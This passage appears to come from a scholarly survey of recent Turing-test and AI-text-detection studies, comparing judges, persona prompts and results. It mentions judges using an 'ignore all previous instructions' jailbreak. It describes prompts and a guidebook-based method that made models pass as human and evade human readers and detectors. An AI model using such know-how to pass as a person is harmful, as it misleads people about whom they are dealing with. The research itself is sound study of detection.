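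The main imitators were two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B. In a short prompt, Jones and Bergen told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. In the "persona" prompt, they also told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. Both prompts included recent news and facts that the human players would share, such as the psychology courses on offer that term.

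For comparison, they included GPT-4o with the short prompt and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. If judges had failed to spot even ELIZA, their failure to spot GPT-4.5 would have meant little.

Jones and Bergen later ran 396 games that lasted a full 15 minutes, with 205 new participants from Prolific. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. The table shows how often judges picked the machine as the human.

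| Imitator | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Both groups, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

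Jones and Bergen count a model as passing unless judges choose it as the human significantly less than half the time. This rule is generous when there are few games. LLaMa-3.1 with the persona passed among the students at 45%, but with only 108 games its true rate could easily have been 36% or 55%. GPT-4.5 passed among Prolific participants even with the short prompt, at 42% of 76 games. Its result with the persona does not depend on the rule being generous, because judges chose it over the real person nearly three times out of four. GPT-5's lead over the human players in the longer games was only just statistically significant.

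The 73% figure also means that judges were right only 27% of the time, so they were misreading a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human players. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that, taken literally, this could count as failing a test of indistinguishability. They reply that people also vary in how human they seem to a stranger, so a successful machine may seem more human than most people. This is reasonable if the test measures, as they believe, how well a player matches the judge's idea of a human. But it makes the result depend even more on who the judge is.

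The persona made a large difference. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans in a Classic Turing Test*, Bergen says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how. Temtsin and colleagues noticed that Jones and Bergen had used a similar persona in an earlier test, and that it strongly resembled Eugene Goostman. They suspected that the model passed the earlier test because of clever prompting.

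Jones and Bergen answer that superficial tricks cannot be enough to pass a three-party test, where the machine has to seem more human than a real person. That is true if judges know what people are like, but a trick can still work if the judges share a mistaken stereotype. If they think slang is a sign of being human, a machine that uses slang can beat a person who writes in full sentences. Jones and Bergen wonder whether the human players would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

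### What the judges asked, and what they knew

Judges made small talk in 61% of the games, for example by asking about the other player's day or job. They asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half of the games. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, although Turing's examples included arithmetic and chess.

The most accurate judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. One such message told the player to ignore all previous instructions. Few judges did either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen point out that models can draw on training text full of descriptions of love and the wind on one's face.

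Judges most often explained their choices by citing the style of the writing (27%) or the flow of the conversation (23%). Explanations that a player seemed human because they did not know something any AI should know were among the most accurate. The Loebner judges of 1991 used similar reasoning when they mistook the Shakespeare enthusiast for a machine. Thirty-five years later, this rule of thumb worked fairly well because wide knowledge had become a sign of a machine.

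Other assumptions about machines still misled judges. Some chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed sarcastic or too rude to be an AI. They expected an AI to behave like newer, more polite programs. ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o with the short prompt.

Jones and Bergen asked participants how familiar they were with the way language models work and how often they used chatbots. Neither answer consistently predicted accuracy in the five-minute games, and neither predicted it in the 15-minute games. This is evidence against a large benefit from ordinary familiarity with AI, but we can infer little from it about experts, because participants rated their own knowledge and none were chosen for their skill at recognising AI text.

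Across all the five-minute games, the students were right 61% of the time and the Prolific participants 47%. Students asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while Prolific participants asked more about emotions and taboo subjects. The choice of questions does not seem to explain much of the gap, because students were more accurate with all but one of the strategies.

Jones and Bergen suggest that students had more in common with the human player and could ask about the latest slang or places to have lunch on campus. Collins and Evans's judges used the same kind of group knowledge, though students have much less in common with each other than blind people or gravitational wave researchers do. Age may also have mattered. The machine's persona was young, as were the students, who averaged 21. The Prolific participants averaged 39, so a judge in that group may have compared a slangy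 machine with a middle-aged person whose writing seemed stiffer. Age did not consistently predict accuracy within the two groups, but the students were too close in age for us to conclude much from that.

### A test without a time limit

At the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, Temtsin and colleagues got almost the opposite result. They tried to follow Turing's instructions more closely and set GPT-4-Turbo against a human player in 37 games with no time limit. The judge identified the machine in 36 of them (97%). In 37 other games a man pretended to be a woman, and judges identified him in 16 (43%), which is not reliably different from guessing. GPT-4-Turbo clearly failed against that baseline, which Copeland attributes to Turing.

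The judges were not AI experts. Temtsin and colleagues followed Turing's rule for the 1952 jury and excluded people from the computer science and philosophy departments. Most participants in the machine games studied psychology or engineering.

Temtsin and colleagues attribute much of their disagreement with earlier studies to the length of the games. Their machine games lasted 14 minutes on average, and only four of all 74 games ended within five minutes. However, Jones and Bergen's 15-minute games were about as long, and judges still chose LLaMa-3.1 and GPT-5 more often than the human. Temtsin and colleagues also found that the length of a game did not predict whether the judge was right. That finding is weaker than it looks, because judges made only one mistake in the machine games and could stop as soon as they spotted the machine.

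The machine and its instructions probably matter more. GPT-4-Turbo was an older model, and its prompt required answers "in formal language for up to two sentences", whereas Jones and Bergen's persona specified slang. The Canterbury prompt also required frequent grammatical errors, but a formal style with mistakes added may look odder than a casual one. Jones and Bergen's judges chose GPT-4o as the human in only 21% of games without a persona, so a poor score for a similar model with an unhelpful prompt is not very surprising.

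Judges may also have identified the machine by how quickly it answered, if nothing else slowed its replies. The Canterbury prompt told GPT-4-Turbo to pause before answering, but a language model cannot delay its replies on instruction. Jones and Bergen's software, by contrast, delayed each message according to its length.

The judges also differed. The Canterbury participants came to a laboratory, practised with a simple chatbot first, and played only one game each, so they may have taken more care than people earning money online. But care alone is unlikely to explain the gap, because Jones and Bergen's Prolific judges identified ELIZA in 83% of the longer games while picking out the human against GPT-5 in only 41%.

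Temtsin and colleagues conclude that recent claims about language models passing the test are unsupported. Their experiment tested one model with one prompt, so it does not justify that conclusion for models in general. It does show that ordinary judges can be almost perfect when the imitation is poor. To separate the explanations, someone would have to give the same judges both prompts, with and without a time limit.

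### Judges who only read, and models as judges

PARRY's judges read interviews that other people had conducted, so they could not ask their own questions. Rathi, Bergen and Jones, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), measured how much this matters. They had 111 undergraduates take part in 616 conversations, in which a judge talked to either a person or a machine and said which it was. Fifty other students from the same population each read 50 of the transcripts and decided whether the judge had talked to a person or a machine. GPT-4o also judged the transcripts.

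| Judge | Right about humans | Right about machines | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in the conversation | 71% | 60% | 64% |
| Students who read transcripts | 73% | 53% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 25% | 49% |

The gap between live judges and readers was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment by the same group, live judges were about 16 percentage points more accurate, but the readers came from a different population. Reading a transcript may be less of a handicap when the reader shares a background with the questioner. The live judges may also have failed to use their advantage because they asked uninformative questions.

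The overall scores can mislead because 395 of the 616 conversations were with machines. A judge who answered "AI" every time would have been right 64% of the time, as often as the live judges were. The separate columns show that the judges did more than guess "AI" every time. They also show that GPT-4o did better than its overall score suggests. It called 81% of the transcripts human, which lowered its score because most of them were of conversations with machines. With equal numbers of humans and machines, it would have been right about 58% of the time, compared with about 63% for the students who read transcripts.

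GPT-4o was particularly bad at recognising its own writing when it had been prompted to write informally and make spelling mistakes. As a judge, it called this imitator human 95% of the time. The student readers did so 84% of the time, more often than they called real people human. Students who said they knew more about language models were no better at judging the transcripts. The readers also didn't improve as they went along, but nobody told them whether they had been right.

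In *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, Zhang, Dellaferrera and colleagues (2022) tested a much wider range of material. Their 1,126 human judges looked at image captions, word associations, conversations and answers to three visual tasks. In one visual task, they decided whether a pattern of eye movements came from a person or a program. Judges who read conversations recognised human speakers 66% of the time and machines 47% of the time. Judges did about as well on captions and worse on word associations.

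The judges' level of education made no significant difference on any of the tasks, which is evidence against the idea that clever or well-educated people are generally better judges. But education is a poor measure of domain expertise. A doctorate in law, for example, doesn't teach anyone how people caption photographs, and Zhang and colleagues did not select judges for knowledge of the tasks or of AI.

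Simple machine judges often did better than people. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on examples labelled with the correct answers. Without seeing the images, it recognised 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, compared with 67% and 46% for people. In the conversation task, it judged single sentences while people judged whole conversations, yet it recognised humans about as well as they did and machines better.

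Unlike the human judges, the classifier had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Zhang and colleagues tested it on conversations with models absent from its training, it did slightly worse than the human judges. They suggest that people might also improve with training, but neither they nor Rathi and colleagues tested this.

Zhang and colleagues later added a live three-party test with GPT-3.5-Turbo, in which judges could ask up to 20 questions. Every judge identified the machine correctly. Some of its replies gave it away by stating that it was an artificial intelligence program. The human players typed on their phones, so differences in the speed and length of replies may also have helped the judges. Being able to ask questions helped a great deal against this weak imitator, whereas Rathi and colleagues found that it helped little against models with better prompts.

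### Should the judges be specialists?

Colby and Hilf counted a simulation as successful if expert judges could not tell it from the real thing, and Feigenbaum later wanted specialist judges too. The claim that a machine is indistinguishable from a person is false if any group can reliably spot the machine, however many other people it fools. A lay judge may fail to spot it only because they lack the relevant knowledge.

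In Jones and Bergen's study, LLaMa-3.1 with the short prompt passed among the Prolific participants, who identified the human in 53% of games, but the students identified the human in 74%. If Jones and Bergen had tested only the Prolific participants, they would have reported that the model was indistinguishable from a person even without a persona.

Specialists are not necessarily better judges. The psychiatrists could not tell patients from a program that gave random replies, and their failure revealed more about the test than about the program. The ordinary judges in Jones and Bergen's study caught ELIZA in about four games out of five, so their failure against GPT-4.5 is better evidence than the psychiatrists' failure against PARRY. However, ELIZA is so crude that catching it does not prove a judge could notice subtler faults.

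It is also hard to say who would count as a specialist in casual conversation, since every adult has a lifetime of practice. The obvious candidates are experts on machines, but Turing excluded them, perhaps because they would spot the machine too easily. Excluding them at Canterbury can have made almost no difference, because the remaining judges spotted the machine in all but one game. Expert knowledge might matter much more against a better imitation. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting specialists in AI or psychology to find out whether anyone can reliably detect the models that fooled their participants.

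Turing's preference for ordinary judges makes most sense when the question is about ordinary people. A panel of computer scientists could not show whether general opinion had changed as Turing forecast. Jones and Bergen worry about programs that pose as humans online to defraud or persuade people. Most victims would not be experts, so a test with expert judges would underestimate the danger.

Testing a claim that a machine can pass as a physicist or a native speaker of a language requires judges who belong to that group, as in later tests with rock climbers and Finnish speakers. Jones and Bergen overstate their result when they write that a machine chosen half the time in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human, because their two groups of judges chose the same model, with the same kind of prompt, at rates 21 percentage points apart.

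## Rock climbers and Finnish speakers as judges of a language model

The sociologist Otto Segersven has adapted Collins and Evans's imitation game by giving the pretender's part to a language model instructed to answer as a member of the group being imitated. In *What Sets Us Apart?* (2024), a research grant summary, Segersven planned games with rock climbers, vegans and scientists to probe what he saw as the limits of AI. Climbers would test AI on bodily experience, vegans on morality and scientists on tacit knowledge.

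### Climbers questioning ChatGPT-4

*Can a machine talk the talk though not climb the rock?* (Segersven and Arminen, 2025) reports a pilot study in which climbers questioned ChatGPT-4 and a fellow climber. The model passed as a climber in several areas of conversation. It used climbing slang convincingly and got the facts right, but the climbers could expose it by asking about experience, especially bodily experience. *Introducing the Competence Imitation Game* (Segersven and Mannila) gives fear and the discipline of training as examples of where the model fell short.

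This seems to support Dreyfus's view that intelligence needs a body. It is also a partial answer to Selinger's challenge to Collins about fluency without a body, because ChatGPT-4 was fluent in most, but not all, of the climbers' language.

However, the model had never taken part in conversations among climbers either, so it had no chance to pick up their tacit knowledge from them. Slang and facts about equipment are easy to find in print, while climbers may write less about how fear affects them halfway up a route. Adding a player who had never climbed but had spent years among climbers would help separate these explanations. If that person also failed when asked about fear, climbing itself would seem to matter. If they passed, long conversation would seem to be enough, at least for someone who already knew what fear was like. ChatGPT-4 is also an old model now, and Segersven and Arminen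 themselves wrote that it "still" fell short.

Choosing judges from a group doesn't guarantee that they will use what the group knows. Segersven and Mannila describe a game in which the judge, a programmer, asked the two players what they did when they got stuck on a task. The model listed sensible steps, such as checking the error messages, breaking the problem into parts and asking colleagues. The human player, also a programmer, said it depended on the problem, and described searching for information first and then asking a colleague who knew the topic. The judge correctly preferred the second answer, partly because the human player had recognised that problems differ and partly because the commas in the model's answer made it read like a list, which suggested an AI.

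Segersven and Mannila interpret this as a judge drawing on programming experience. The remark about commas instead shows familiarity with AI, and someone who had never programmed could have made it. Even the point that problems differ is not specific to programming, since it would also apply to plumbing or teaching.

### A Turing test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a language model to fail a Turing test in Finnish. They preregistered this prediction, meaning they put it and their planned analysis on record beforehand. They expected judges to identify the machine more often than chance, partly because models have much less Finnish than English text to learn from. Everyday spoken Finnish also differs markedly from the formal language, and publicly available text may not represent it well. Finns use AI a lot, so they might recognise its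 writing. Finally, in earlier games between people, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

The test ran online over two weeks in May 2026, with participants from Tampere University's database. Each participant judged one person while answering questions from another. The judge sent each question to the human player and ChatGPT 5.2, and both answers appeared together so that reply speed would not reveal the machine. The judge then guessed which answer was the human's, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three such rounds, the judge made a final decision based on the whole conversation. Games had no time limit and lasted between 30 and 100 minutes. Of the 66 people who registered, 36 completed the experiment.

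Most unusually, Segersven and Henttonen gave the model the description of the experiment that human participants received and asked it to suggest a prompt that would make a language model believable as the imitator. They did this because a researcher who writes the persona contributes to the model's performance, and others may find that contribution hard to reproduce in another language or for another group.

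The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35, chatting casually and used to typing quickly on a phone. This person should seem ordinary rather than clever or helpful. The prompt recommended everyday expressions, unfinished sentences, small hesitations and some inconsistency, and allowed the model to forget details, dodge questions or be mildly sarcastic. It warned against lists, balanced arguments, constant friendly agreement and understanding everything too quickly. Segersven and Henttonen added only an instruction to match the length of the human player's answer.

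The model's persona is similar to the slangy young person that Jones and Bergen invented for GPT-4.5, so a model can apparently work out for itself much of what researchers had been telling it. Segersven and Henttonen acknowledge that their method does not remove the researcher completely. The procedure is also easier to repeat than the prompt itself, since a model may write something different when asked again.

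The judges did no better than chance, contrary to Segersven and Henttonen's prediction. Of the final decisions, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided, for an identification ratio of 0.03. The researchers counted a choice as undecided if the judge gave it the lowest confidence rating. The separate rounds had similar results, with 66 right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided, a ratio of −0.02.

### What the judges looked for

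Segersven and Henttonen read the judges' reasons in all 178 rounds and sorted them into five strategies by what the judge mainly relied on.

| Strategy | What the judge relied on | Rounds | Identification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfhood | Memories, feelings, tastes, routines | 73 | 0.14 |
| Linguistic | Slang, grammar, spelling, choice of words | 58 | −0.35 |
| Technical | Known or supposed features and limits of language models | 24 | 0.29 |
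| Situated | Signs of a body and senses in a physical place | 14 | 0.00 |
| Sequential | Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 |

The judges' overall score looks like guessing, but it combines one strategy that misled them badly, relying on language, with others that may have helped a little. In the rounds where they relied on language, they were wrong about 20 more times than they were right. In the other 120 rounds, they were right about 16 more times than they were wrong, or 0.13 per round. Half of the 36 judges relied on language in their first round, and 30 did so at least once. English-speaking judges also pay attention to style. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) found that style was the main basis for 35% of decisions in a public online test.

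Looking for signs of a body helped the climbers identify ChatGPT-4 but gave the Finnish judges no advantage. This is weak evidence because there were only 14 rounds, and the Finnish judges faced a newer model. The climbers could also ask about a demanding activity they shared, whereas two Finns chosen at random may share little bodily experience beyond what everyone has. The categories don't match exactly either, because a question about fear on a rock face could count as selfhood.

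In one round, the judge asked what advice the players would give their 10-year-old selves. One player advised worrying less about what other people thought and doing things you like even if they are a bit embarrassing, and said it was fine if not everything worked out straight away. The other advised taking up exercise earlier, not rushing to decide on a career, and buying Bitcoin on turning 18. The judge chose the first player as the human because of a missing comma and the word *mee*, a spoken form of *mene* ("go"), which Segersven and Henttonen translate as "gonna".

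They present this as an example of the strategy that misled judges, so the first player was presumably the machine. Its advice could have come from almost anyone, while the Bitcoin tip is more specific and funnier. The round counts as linguistic because the judge asked a question about the self but decided based on the spelling. Considering the content might have helped, though a machine could also have made the Bitcoin joke.

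Sixteen judges mentioned colloquial language in a total of 23 rounds, always as a sign of a human. They were right in 2 of these rounds, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6, a ratio of −0.57. Colloquial language did help distinguish the two, but it was more often a sign of the model.

Treating slang as a sign of the model would not be reliable elsewhere either, because the prompt had told the model to write casually. Some of the human players may also have written more carefully than they would to a friend because they were taking part in a university study. With a different prompt, or with players used to chatting together, slang could again be a sign of the human.

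Segersven and Henttonen report that language has consistently been the most accurate clue in games between humans. Human outsiders tend to slip up in how the group speaks, even after learning the facts about it. The language model had no such trouble with everyday Finnish, at least in short typed answers. A Finnish judge who had learned from experience that outsiders sound wrong would therefore have been using a rule that works on humans but not on the model.

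### How much 36 games can show

Segersven and Henttonen counted the model as passing if the judges' final score did not differ significantly from chance. Like Jones and Bergen's rule, this makes passing easier when there are few games. The 36 judges had an average identification ratio of 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.97. The standard error is therefore about 0.16 (0.97 divided by the square root of 36), and the 95% interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.30 to 0.36.

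If nobody abstains, a ratio of 0.36 means being right 68% of the time. The final decisions are therefore compatible with either moderate skill or a moderate tendency to be wrong. If each judge really had a 65% chance of being right, an experiment with 36 judges would fail to detect this about half the time, and the model would pass. The interval just excludes 0.4, which corresponds to Turing's 70%, so the claim that the model met his forecast is safer than the claim that nobody could tell it from a person.

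The separate rounds are better evidence that the judges had little skill. The ratio for these rounds, averaged by judge, was −0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.53, giving an interval of about −0.21 to 0.15. The judges were therefore probably not much good at picking the human from a single pair of answers. They could still have done better in their final decisions, where they could weigh all the answers together, but the scores don't show that they did.

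Segersven and Henttonen had also expected Finnish judges to be more accurate than American ones, but this result is less clear. Jones and Bergen's judges were right in 27% of games against GPT-4.5 with a persona, a ratio of −0.46, which is well below the Finnish interval. In the longer games against GPT-5, they were right 41% of the time, a ratio of −0.18, which is within the interval. The Finns did better than the Americans who faced GPT-4.5, but the models and prompts differed too much to attribute this to the Finnish language or the judges.

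Telling the model how long the human's answer was may have helped it, because judges could not use length as a clue, as sighted judges probably did with accounts of crossing a road. Segersven and Henttonen defend the instruction by arguing that judges might otherwise have identified the machine from an accident of the set-up instead of its grasp of Finnish life. That is reasonable, but how much people choose to write is also part of how they talk. When a human player answered in four words, the instruction also indicated to the model that a brief answer was normal. Segersven and Henttonen say the effect is unclear and suggest running the test with and without the instruction.

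Segersven and Henttonen report the significance of two strategies inconsistently. In their table, they describe the technical strategy as producing significantly more right answers than wrong ones, but in their text they give p = .059 and call it only a trend. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the strategy made no difference, which is above the usual 5% limit for significance. Selfhood is below that limit, at p = .043, but they don't describe it as significant in the table. They may have swapped the two descriptions by mistake.

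Both figures compare a strategy with all the other rounds, including the linguistic ones, where the judges did very badly, so they don't show that either strategy beats guessing. In the technical rounds, the judges were right about seven more times than they were wrong. If they had guessed, and abstained about as often as they did overall, the gap between right and wrong answers would have been at least that large, in either direction, about 15% of the time. For the selfhood rounds, the figure is over 20%. The poor score in the linguistic rounds is much harder to attribute to chance (p < .001 against the other rounds).

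Sorting the rounds was partly a matter of opinion. Segersven and Henttonen sorted them independently, disagreed about 69 of the 178, and settled those by discussion. The figures for colloquial language depend less on opinion, because they count the rounds in which a judge explicitly mentioned such language.

### Knowing Finnish and knowing what a model can write

Segersven and Henttonen name four factors that determine the result of a test like theirs:

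- how well the model knows the domain
- how the researchers prompt it
- how many signs of membership the human participants share and can recognise
- what those participants know about AI

The third factor comes from the work on active and latent groups, and the fourth is close to AI familiarity. The climbing pilot and the Finnish test differ in the model and the group, and perhaps in the other factors too, so we cannot tell from comparing them which factor made their results differ. Segersven and Henttonen propose varying the factors systematically and have made their software publicly available for this purpose.

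Their evidence for the fourth factor comes from the reasons judges gave, because they did not measure what each judge knew about AI. They asked people who registered how often they used language models, and 55 of the 66 (83%) used one at least monthly. But they did not link these answers to the games, so they could not check whether daily users were better judges. In Jones and Bergen's online test, people who knew more about language models were more accurate, but their later three-party study found no consistent effect.

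Using a chatbot regularly may not teach people much about what it can imitate. Someone who asks for help with a report will usually get tidy, formal prose, and could reasonably conclude that chatbots always write that way. The Finnish participants had read that the model had been told to pretend to be human, yet 16 of the 36 still treated colloquial language as a sign that the model had not written the text.

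These judges were probably right that the answers were in natural colloquial Finnish, which takes a good knowledge of the language to recognise, but they wrongly believed that a machine could not write that way. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that strong insider knowledge can lead to wrong identifications when people combine it with outdated assumptions about AI. A foreigner who could not tell *mee* from *mene* would have missed the clue and might have judged more accurately by guessing.

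## Dennett scholars and frequent ChatGPT users as judges of authorship

Domain expertise and AI familiarity are easier to compare in two experiments with English texts than in the Finnish test, because each experiment included judges who were strong in one of the two. The earlier experiment, run before ChatGPT existed, included specialists on the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In the later one, the judges read general-interest articles, and the most accurate judges regularly used language models for writing.

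### Dennett's answer among four imitations

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, by training it further on Dennett's writing so that its output would resemble his. They then asked Dennett and the model the same ten philosophical questions. Because GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, they presented each question to it as part of an interview in which Dennett was about to answer.

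The researchers collected four machine answers to each question without selecting the best ones. They discarded some answers under fixed rules, mainly for length, since a one-line reply would have stood out beside a full paragraph from Dennett. The remaining answers were typical of the model's usable output, but the rules also removed failures that might have shown it was a machine in a live conversation.

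The judges saw all five answers to a question and had to pick Dennett's, so guessing would give a score of 20%.

| Judges | Number | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 51% |
| Readers of a philosophy blog | 302 | 48% |
| Online research participants | 98 | 24% |

Schwitzgebel and colleagues had expected the experts to get 80% right. A judge who recognised Dennett's answer to 39% of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 51%. The online participants' score corresponds to recognising his answer to only about 5% of them.

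Knowing philosophy clearly helped, but it is harder to say whether knowing Dennett's work in particular did. The experts scored only three points higher than the blog readers, and with 25 experts a gap that small could easily be chance. The blog readers had also chosen to take a quiz about Dennett, and many had presumably read some of his work. The online participants had a slightly different task, since they had to find the answer by an "actual human philosopher" rather than Dennett's answer specifically. That probably explains little of the gap between them and the other two groups, because Dennett's name would not have helped someone who had never read him.

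### Where the experts went wrong

On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. One was about whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. The other was about whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs.

The model may have done well because Dennett wrote at length on both subjects, which gave it plenty of material to imitate and the experts plenty of familiar phrases to recognise in its answers. Experts who look for the most typical Dennett answer may also be at a disadvantage, because a model trained on his books is good at producing typical answers, while Dennett was free to say something new. But with only 25 votes divided among five answers, a few different votes could have put a different answer first.

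Some answers contained clues that had little to do with philosophy, such as the use of first names. Someone who knew how Dennett usually referred to his colleagues could use these clues without considering the argument. The experts' 51% may therefore slightly overstate how well they could recognise Dennett's thinking. The organisers of Collins's gravitational-wave test had tried to remove such clues.

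Schwitzgebel and colleagues found that a fine-tuned GPT-3 could produce short passages that specialists often failed to tell from Dennett's own. They do not claim that the model was a philosopher, or call their experiment a Turing test. The judges could neither choose the questions nor follow up on an answer, and a few follow-up questions would probably have exposed GPT-3. An expert who picked a machine's answer on free will had judged that it sounded like Dennett, not necessarily that it was true or well argued.

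### Nine readers and 300 articles

By late 2024, some people had spent many hours reading and correcting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, tested whether this made them better judges. They took 150 non-fiction articles from eight American publications, including the New York Times and National Geographic. For each one, a language model wrote an article of similar length from the same title and subtitle. The judges read the articles in random order without their titles. They labelled each as human or AI without being told whether they were right, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the clues and explained their answer in a paragraph.

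People wrote half of the 300 articles, which came in five batches of 60. GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch and Claude 3.5 Sonnet those in the second. The third batch used GPT-4o again, with an added paraphrasing step. The last two used o1-pro, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, first with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to sound human.

Four of the nine judges never used language models or used them only for things other than writing. In the first batch, they caught 57% of the AI articles but also flagged 52% of the human ones as AI, so they were hardly better than guessing. Their average confidence was nevertheless 4.03 out of 5. The other five judges often used language models for writing, and they caught 93% of the AI articles while flagging only 3% of the human ones.

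Skill with words does not explain why some judges did better than others. Three of the four weaker judges worked with text. One was a writer, one did transcription and editing, and one was an English tutor, copywriter and author. The fourth worked in finance and operations and used chatbots every day, but not for writing. In this very small group, neither writing for a living nor using chatbots daily was enough on its own.

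Russell and colleagues chose the five judges partly for their results, although the paper's title suggests that frequent users in general are accurate. They wanted to find the upper limit of human performance. One judge in their pilot study, who edited AI text daily, had scored almost perfectly, so they recruited ten more people who had edited AI text, used models often and had a professional background in editing or writing. Five of these ten got at least four out of five articles right in a short trial, and four of those five then got at least 54 out of 60 right in the first batch.

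Six of the ten recruits with the right background did not qualify. The trial used articles that most pilot judges had got wrong, so some people who failed it may still have been good at spotting ordinary AI text. Those who passed had real skill, since a guesser would pass the short trial about 19% of the time but would almost never get 54 out of 60. But these judges were chosen partly on their results in the first batch, so the other four batches are a fairer test. Their average accuracy was 95% in the first batch and 90% in the rest, which also included harder texts.

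The table covers all 300 articles and includes a version of Pangram, a commercial AI text detector, that was trained to recognise text someone has tried to disguise.

| Judge | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly flagged | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent user 1 | 97% | 7% | 95% |
| Frequent user 2 | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Frequent user 3 | 59% | 2% | 79% |
| Frequent user 4 | 97% | 6% | 96% |
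| Frequent user 5 | 93% | 1% | 96% |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Pangram | 99% | 3% | 98% |

The majority vote of the five frequent ChatGPT users was wrong about only one article, written by o1-pro. If five judges were each right 91% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on about two of 300 articles. The frequent users did about as well as that, probably because they relied on different clues. Voting would have helped the weaker judges little, since the majority vote of five people who are each right 52.5% of the time is right only about 55% of the time.

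### What the frequent users noticed

The frequent users mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, and grammar and punctuation in 25%. They mentioned originality, meaning whether the article had any surprises or humour, in about a quarter of their explanations, and quotations in nearly as many. Quotations in AI articles tended to sound as formal as the surrounding text, with every speaker talking the same way.

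The weaker judges also looked at vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words models overused, such as "testament" and "crucial". The weaker judges expected human writing to be more grammatical than AI writing, but the frequent users knew that people make more mistakes. The weaker judges also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, so they mistook many ordinary news articles for AI text.

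The frequent users had mostly learned how often certain features occur in AI text. This knowledge leads to errors when a human writer has the same habits, and vocabulary came up in 31% of the explanations for wrongly flagged human articles. It can also be incomplete. Some 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone called Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five judges noticed the names.

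Judges might also have caught the same articles through domain expertise. The models had instructions to quote relevant experts, and GPT-4o invented people such as Sarah Thompson. A specialist might have known that no such researcher existed, while the frequent user only had to notice that the name was typical of AI. Russell and colleagues did not study factual accuracy because their judges didn't seem to rely on it much. They also chose articles that anyone could understand, so the experiment cannot show how a specialist unfamiliar with AI would have done on a specialist text.

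Users who were familiar with one model could mostly recognise text from another. Only one of the five listed Claude among the models they used, yet three of the other four identified at least 97% of its articles. The fourth, user 2, identified 80% and flagged 30% of the human articles in the same batch as AI-generated. User 2 relied more than the others on a list of AI words and did not know which of them Claude tends to use.

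### Paraphrasing and humanising

For the paraphrased batch, GPT-4o rewrote its articles one sentence at a time. Russell and colleagues also gave it the names from the human versions, so that a typical AI choice such as "Sarah Thompson" would not reveal that the text was AI-written. The judges' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles. The judges mentioned AI vocabulary in 88% of their correct explanations, compared with 70% for the original GPT-4o articles, probably because the paraphrasing model tended to use the same words as the model that wrote the first draft.

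The humanised batch was a tougher test because it was written to avoid the clues the judges looked for. Russell and colleagues paid each of the five judges $45 for a list of those clues and combined the lists into a guidebook. They gave o1-pro the guidebook, along with examples of human and AI articles, and told it to write something that would fool a reader who followed the guidebook. They chose this method after trying several others, because it could evade detection by the first author.

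Four of the five judges still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles. But they were less confident, and user 1 flagged 23% of the human articles in this batch, compared with none or almost none in the first three batches. Some signs of AI remained despite the instructions. For example, the model now mentioned real people, but it gave them titles such as "Dr." much more often than journalists do.

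User 3 detected none of the 30 humanised articles and only five of the 30 that o1-pro wrote under ordinary instructions, after detecting at least 87% in each of the first three batches. User 3 took contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human author, but o1-pro used them freely. The Finnish judges made the same mistake about colloquial language. User 3 was a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, so even someone with professional skill and heavy use can rely on a rule that fails on a new model.

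Most of the automatic detectors caught fewer of the humanised articles than the judges did. GPTZero, another commercial program, caught 47% of them, and Binoculars, a free one, caught 7%. Pangram caught 97%, though it flagged 10% of the human-written articles in that batch.

Russell and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the guidebook and asked it to judge the articles. With the best instructions, it caught 78% of all the AI articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones, but it caught only one of the 30 humanised articles. The judges may have known more than they wrote down, which would make part of their skill tacit knowledge of the kind Collins describes. Or the guidebook may have been adequate and GPT-4o may have applied it poorly. Later models make the second explanation more plausible.

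### Linguists and examiners

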